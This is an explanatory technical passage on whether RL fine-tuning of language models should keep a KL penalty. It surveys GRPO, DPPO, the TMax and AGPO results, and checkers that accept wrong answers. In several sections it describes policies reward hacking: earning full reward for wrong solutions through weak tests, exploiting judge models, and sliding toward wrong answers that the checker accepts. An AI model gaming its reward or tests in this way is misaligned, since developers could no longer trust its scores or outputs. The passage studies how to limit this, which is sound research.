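Long training also requires large changes to the policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, reports that proponents of dropping the penalty, including the 2025 papers on DAPO and Dr. GRPO, consider it needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. The optimal policy under the penalty gives little support to this argument. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so even β = 0.1 would raise a 1% success rate to 99.6%.

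In practice, though, learning to reason also changes wording that has no effect on correctness. If a 10,000-token response diverges by 0.05 nats per token, the total is 500 nats. At β = 0.001, the resulting KL penalty cancels half the reward for a correct answer.

Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because a reference model is a frozen copy that must score every response. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so a copy would take 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per parameter. The saving is probably secondary, since training typically needs several times as much memory for gradients and optimizer state.

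According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5, a 2026 open-weight model, removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. ProRL is an exception because it keeps a very small penalty and resets the reference model.

Removing the penalty does not always lead to runaway divergence. Lambert shows a run with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at β = 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million responses while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Pass-or-fail rewards help limit this divergence because when every response in a GRPO group is correct, all the advantages are zero and that prompt stops changing the policy.

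### A small penalty in TMax

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete command-line tasks, using tests to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of such tasks. Lambert, a co-author, says they also tried a small KL penalty. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has no KL penalty (β = 0).

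The recipe still includes a form of early stopping. Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps, evaluated the policy every 100 and reported the checkpoint that scored best on a second benchmark, because training on some datasets led to collapse late in the run. The model card for Ai2's *tmax 9b* gives step 200 as the best checkpoint. If developers discard the checkpoints after a collapse anyway, a penalty that softens the collapse helps little but still lowers reward. The comparison also provides little evidence about the reward-KL frontier, because Lambert describes the trade-off only in terms of reward and stability and doesn't compare reward at equal divergence.

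A language model judged that 76.4% of the original tasks had tests too weak to ensure a correct solution, and that 10.9% revealed the answer in the files available at the start. Ivison and colleagues had a language model repair the faulty tasks and dropped those it could not fix. Without these repairs, a policy could have earned full reward for wrong solutions, as it can with a flawed reward model.

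### Limiting divergence from the policy that generated the data

Lambert argues that agent training now fails mainly because the current policy drifts from the policy that generated the training data. An attempt at a task may take more than 20 turns, and the policy may change before it ends. The software that generates responses also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical weights. In TMax, instability grew when attempts exceeded 10 turns and was absent below five.

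PPO's clip was meant to control this drift, but it limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), gives a token zero gradient if two conditions hold:

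- the estimated divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the data exceeds a threshold δ;
- the update would push the token's probability further from its old value.

The simplest version estimates the divergence by treating the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as another. As *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains, this limits the absolute change in the token's probability instead of the relative change. The table applies both rules to two examples from Qi and colleagues, with TMax's threshold of δ = 0.1 and a PPO clip of 0.2.

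| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO | Absolute change | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Blocks a further rise | 0.0099 | Allows it |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows a further fall | 0.19 | Blocks it |

DPPO trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model more stably than GRPO did and to a higher score on AIME 2024. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use related rules that remove the gradient from tokens whose probabilities have moved too far.

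Like PPO's clip, these limits do not bound the policy's total distance from the initial model. A token could rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.91 over nine batches without exceeding a limit of 0.1 per batch. With all other tokens grouped together, the divergence from the initial model at that position would be 3.9 nats.

Nor do the limits test whether the reward is right. Qi and colleagues prove that an update changes average reward by at least

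L − 4MD,

where L is the gain estimated from the old policy's responses, M is the largest absolute reward and D is the total variation distance between the two policies, summed over the tokens of a response. Every reward in this bound is the one that training optimizes. If that reward overrates a response, the theorem can guarantee progress toward it. The guarantee is also very weak for long responses. With rewards of at most 1, an average distance of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens makes the last term 4, more than any possible gain.

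DPPO could speed up the exploitation of a flawed reward because it can make rare tokens likely in fewer batches. If each batch changes the probability as much as the method allows, PPO needs 26 batches to raise a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, while DPPO needs one. This helps when the token begins a good line of reasoning, but it also lets the policy learn responses whose reward is too high sooner.

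### The cost of a small penalty in mathematics

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems, comparing β = 0 with two very small coefficients. With their method, the model learns mostly from wrong answers. For example, when half the answers in a group are correct, correct answers get an advantage of 0.45 and wrong ones −1.45, instead of GRPO's 1 and −1. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt.

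| β | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GaoKao 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 38.6% | 30.1% | 11.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.0005 | 76.8% | 38.0% | 29.2% | 10.3% | 60.8% |
| 0.001 | 76.3% | 37.4% | 28.5% | 10.0% | 60.1% |

Accuracy fell with each increase in β on all five benchmarks, by an average of 1.3 points from the lowest setting to the highest. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts changed by less than one point. The figures have no error bars, and all five benchmarks test the same three policies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experiments would be.

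Much of AGPO's lead over GRPO on a single attempt could come from dropping the penalty. Xu and colleagues ran GRPO at β = 0.005, and it scored 76.2%, 37.5% and 28.4% on the first three benchmarks, within 0.1 points of AGPO at β = 0.001 in the sweep. With 256 attempts, however, AGPO kept a clear lead over GRPO at every β.

Without the penalty, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps. As in TMax, β = 0 gave the best checkpoint, but only if training stopped in time. Xu and colleagues also think their emphasis on wrong answers makes the penalty less necessary than in PPO and GRPO, so the result may not hold for those methods.

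### When the check measures the wrong thing

In *Where to Look*, a weaker penalty did more damage, even though a program could check the reward exactly. Training rewarded the model for choosing the same next move as an expert. At β = 0.01, the policy matched the expert 72% of the time but reached the target viewpoint in only 9.4% of episodes. If errors were independent, a policy with 72% accuracy per move would make ten correct moves in a row only 4% of the time. The trained policy had also seen only positions on the expert's path, so it never learned to recover from a mistake.

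The paper reports no success rate at β = 0, so it is unknown whether removing the penalty would have been even worse. A second version of the training, also at β = 0.01, rewarded whole episodes for approaching the target and stopping there. It raised an untrained model's success rate from 0% to 26.2%, whereas rewarding single moves raised success only from 2.8% to 3.6%. The second version also let the model see its earlier views, which may have helped, but changing what the training rewarded still seems to have mattered more than the choice of β.

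### Which accepted answers the policy keeps

A pass-or-fail reward gives every accepted answer the same score. At β = 0, a policy that always gives one accepted answer therefore scores as well as one that gives many. Dymetman shows that as a positive β approaches zero, the optimal policy instead approaches the reference model restricted to accepted answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference model gives the three accepted answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, their probabilities under the optimal policy approach 20%, 44% and 36%.

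A real network may not be able to represent that limit exactly, and a small penalty may then not preserve variety. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in this example. The first stays close to the limit, and 93% of its answers are accepted. The second has 98% of its answers accepted but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The penalized objective prefers the second policy whenever β is below about 0.064.

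Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, measured how strong the penalty must be to preserve the reference model's preferences among equally rewarded outputs. In small transformers trained with GRPO, the policy went from losing these preferences to preserving them somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. At β = 0.04 and above, it reproduced them almost exactly. Without a penalty, it settled on one output for each rewarded class, whatever the context.

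In larger models, by contrast, training without a penalty multiplied the log-odds between equally rewarded outputs by 10 to 20. These were Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A tenfold increase turns a 60–40 preference into 98–2. With a penalty, the original preferences returned within 1,000 steps at β = 0.3 or more, but at β = 0.04 this took up to 10,000 steps in the one run that continued that long. A 500-step run like TMax's could therefore end well before a weak penalty has this effect. These thresholds depend on the reward scale and the model, so they are not direct recommendations for other recipes.

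Preserving the reference model's preferences helps only if those preferences are good. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time. At the penalized optimum, the wrong answer makes up 20% of accepted responses at every β. The penalty helps if unpenalized training would increase that share and hurts if it would reduce it.

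*Wrong the Same Way* found both patterns in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 multiplication problems. Because the problems share weights, rejecting a wrong answer on one problem tends to make that answer less likely on all of them, and accepting it tends to make it more likely. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced the share of accepted responses that were wrong from 12.8% to 2.5%. A strong penalty lowered accuracy in this setting. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, training with GRPO raised the share by 66 percentage points. A strong penalty should prevent most of that increase by keeping the policy close to the reference model's mix of answers.

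Correcting the checker can help more than the penalty in such cases. In one comparison, removing the wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem gave 38 points more accuracy than removing the same number of scattered errors. The difference was 8 points at the lower learning rate that a developer would probably have chosen.

### How far this applies to learned preference rewards

Learned rewards lack the natural stopping point of a pass-or-fail check. A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns small differences into large advantages. In a group of two, scores of 8.90 and 8.92 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 9. Training can therefore keep changing the policy long after the score differences have become meaningless, and the reward model may become less accurate as the policy changes.

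The need for a KL penalty depends on whether the policy can exploit the scoring, not on whether the task has a correct answer. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics runs, policies exploited a judge model that had the correct answers, and a KL penalty reduced the damage. This is a reason not to copy β = 0 from mathematics or coding recipes into preference training. But a penalty may not be enough, since no coefficient in Liu and colleagues' sweep with a learned judge prevented reward hacking.

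Limits on each update carry over more readily, since long responses and mismatched software cause the same numerical problems under any reward. A developer who combines both kinds of reward could also use β = 0 on prompts with reliable checks and a positive β on the rest. This would not completely separate the two groups, because what the model learns from mathematics prompts also affects its answers to other prompts.

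The evidence that a penalty lowers reward is the hardest to apply to learned rewards. In AGPO's sweep, a lower score meant fewer correct answers. With a learned reward, a penalty can lower the score by preventing the policy from exploiting the reward model, so developers need a separate measure of quality to tell whether a lower score means a worse policy.
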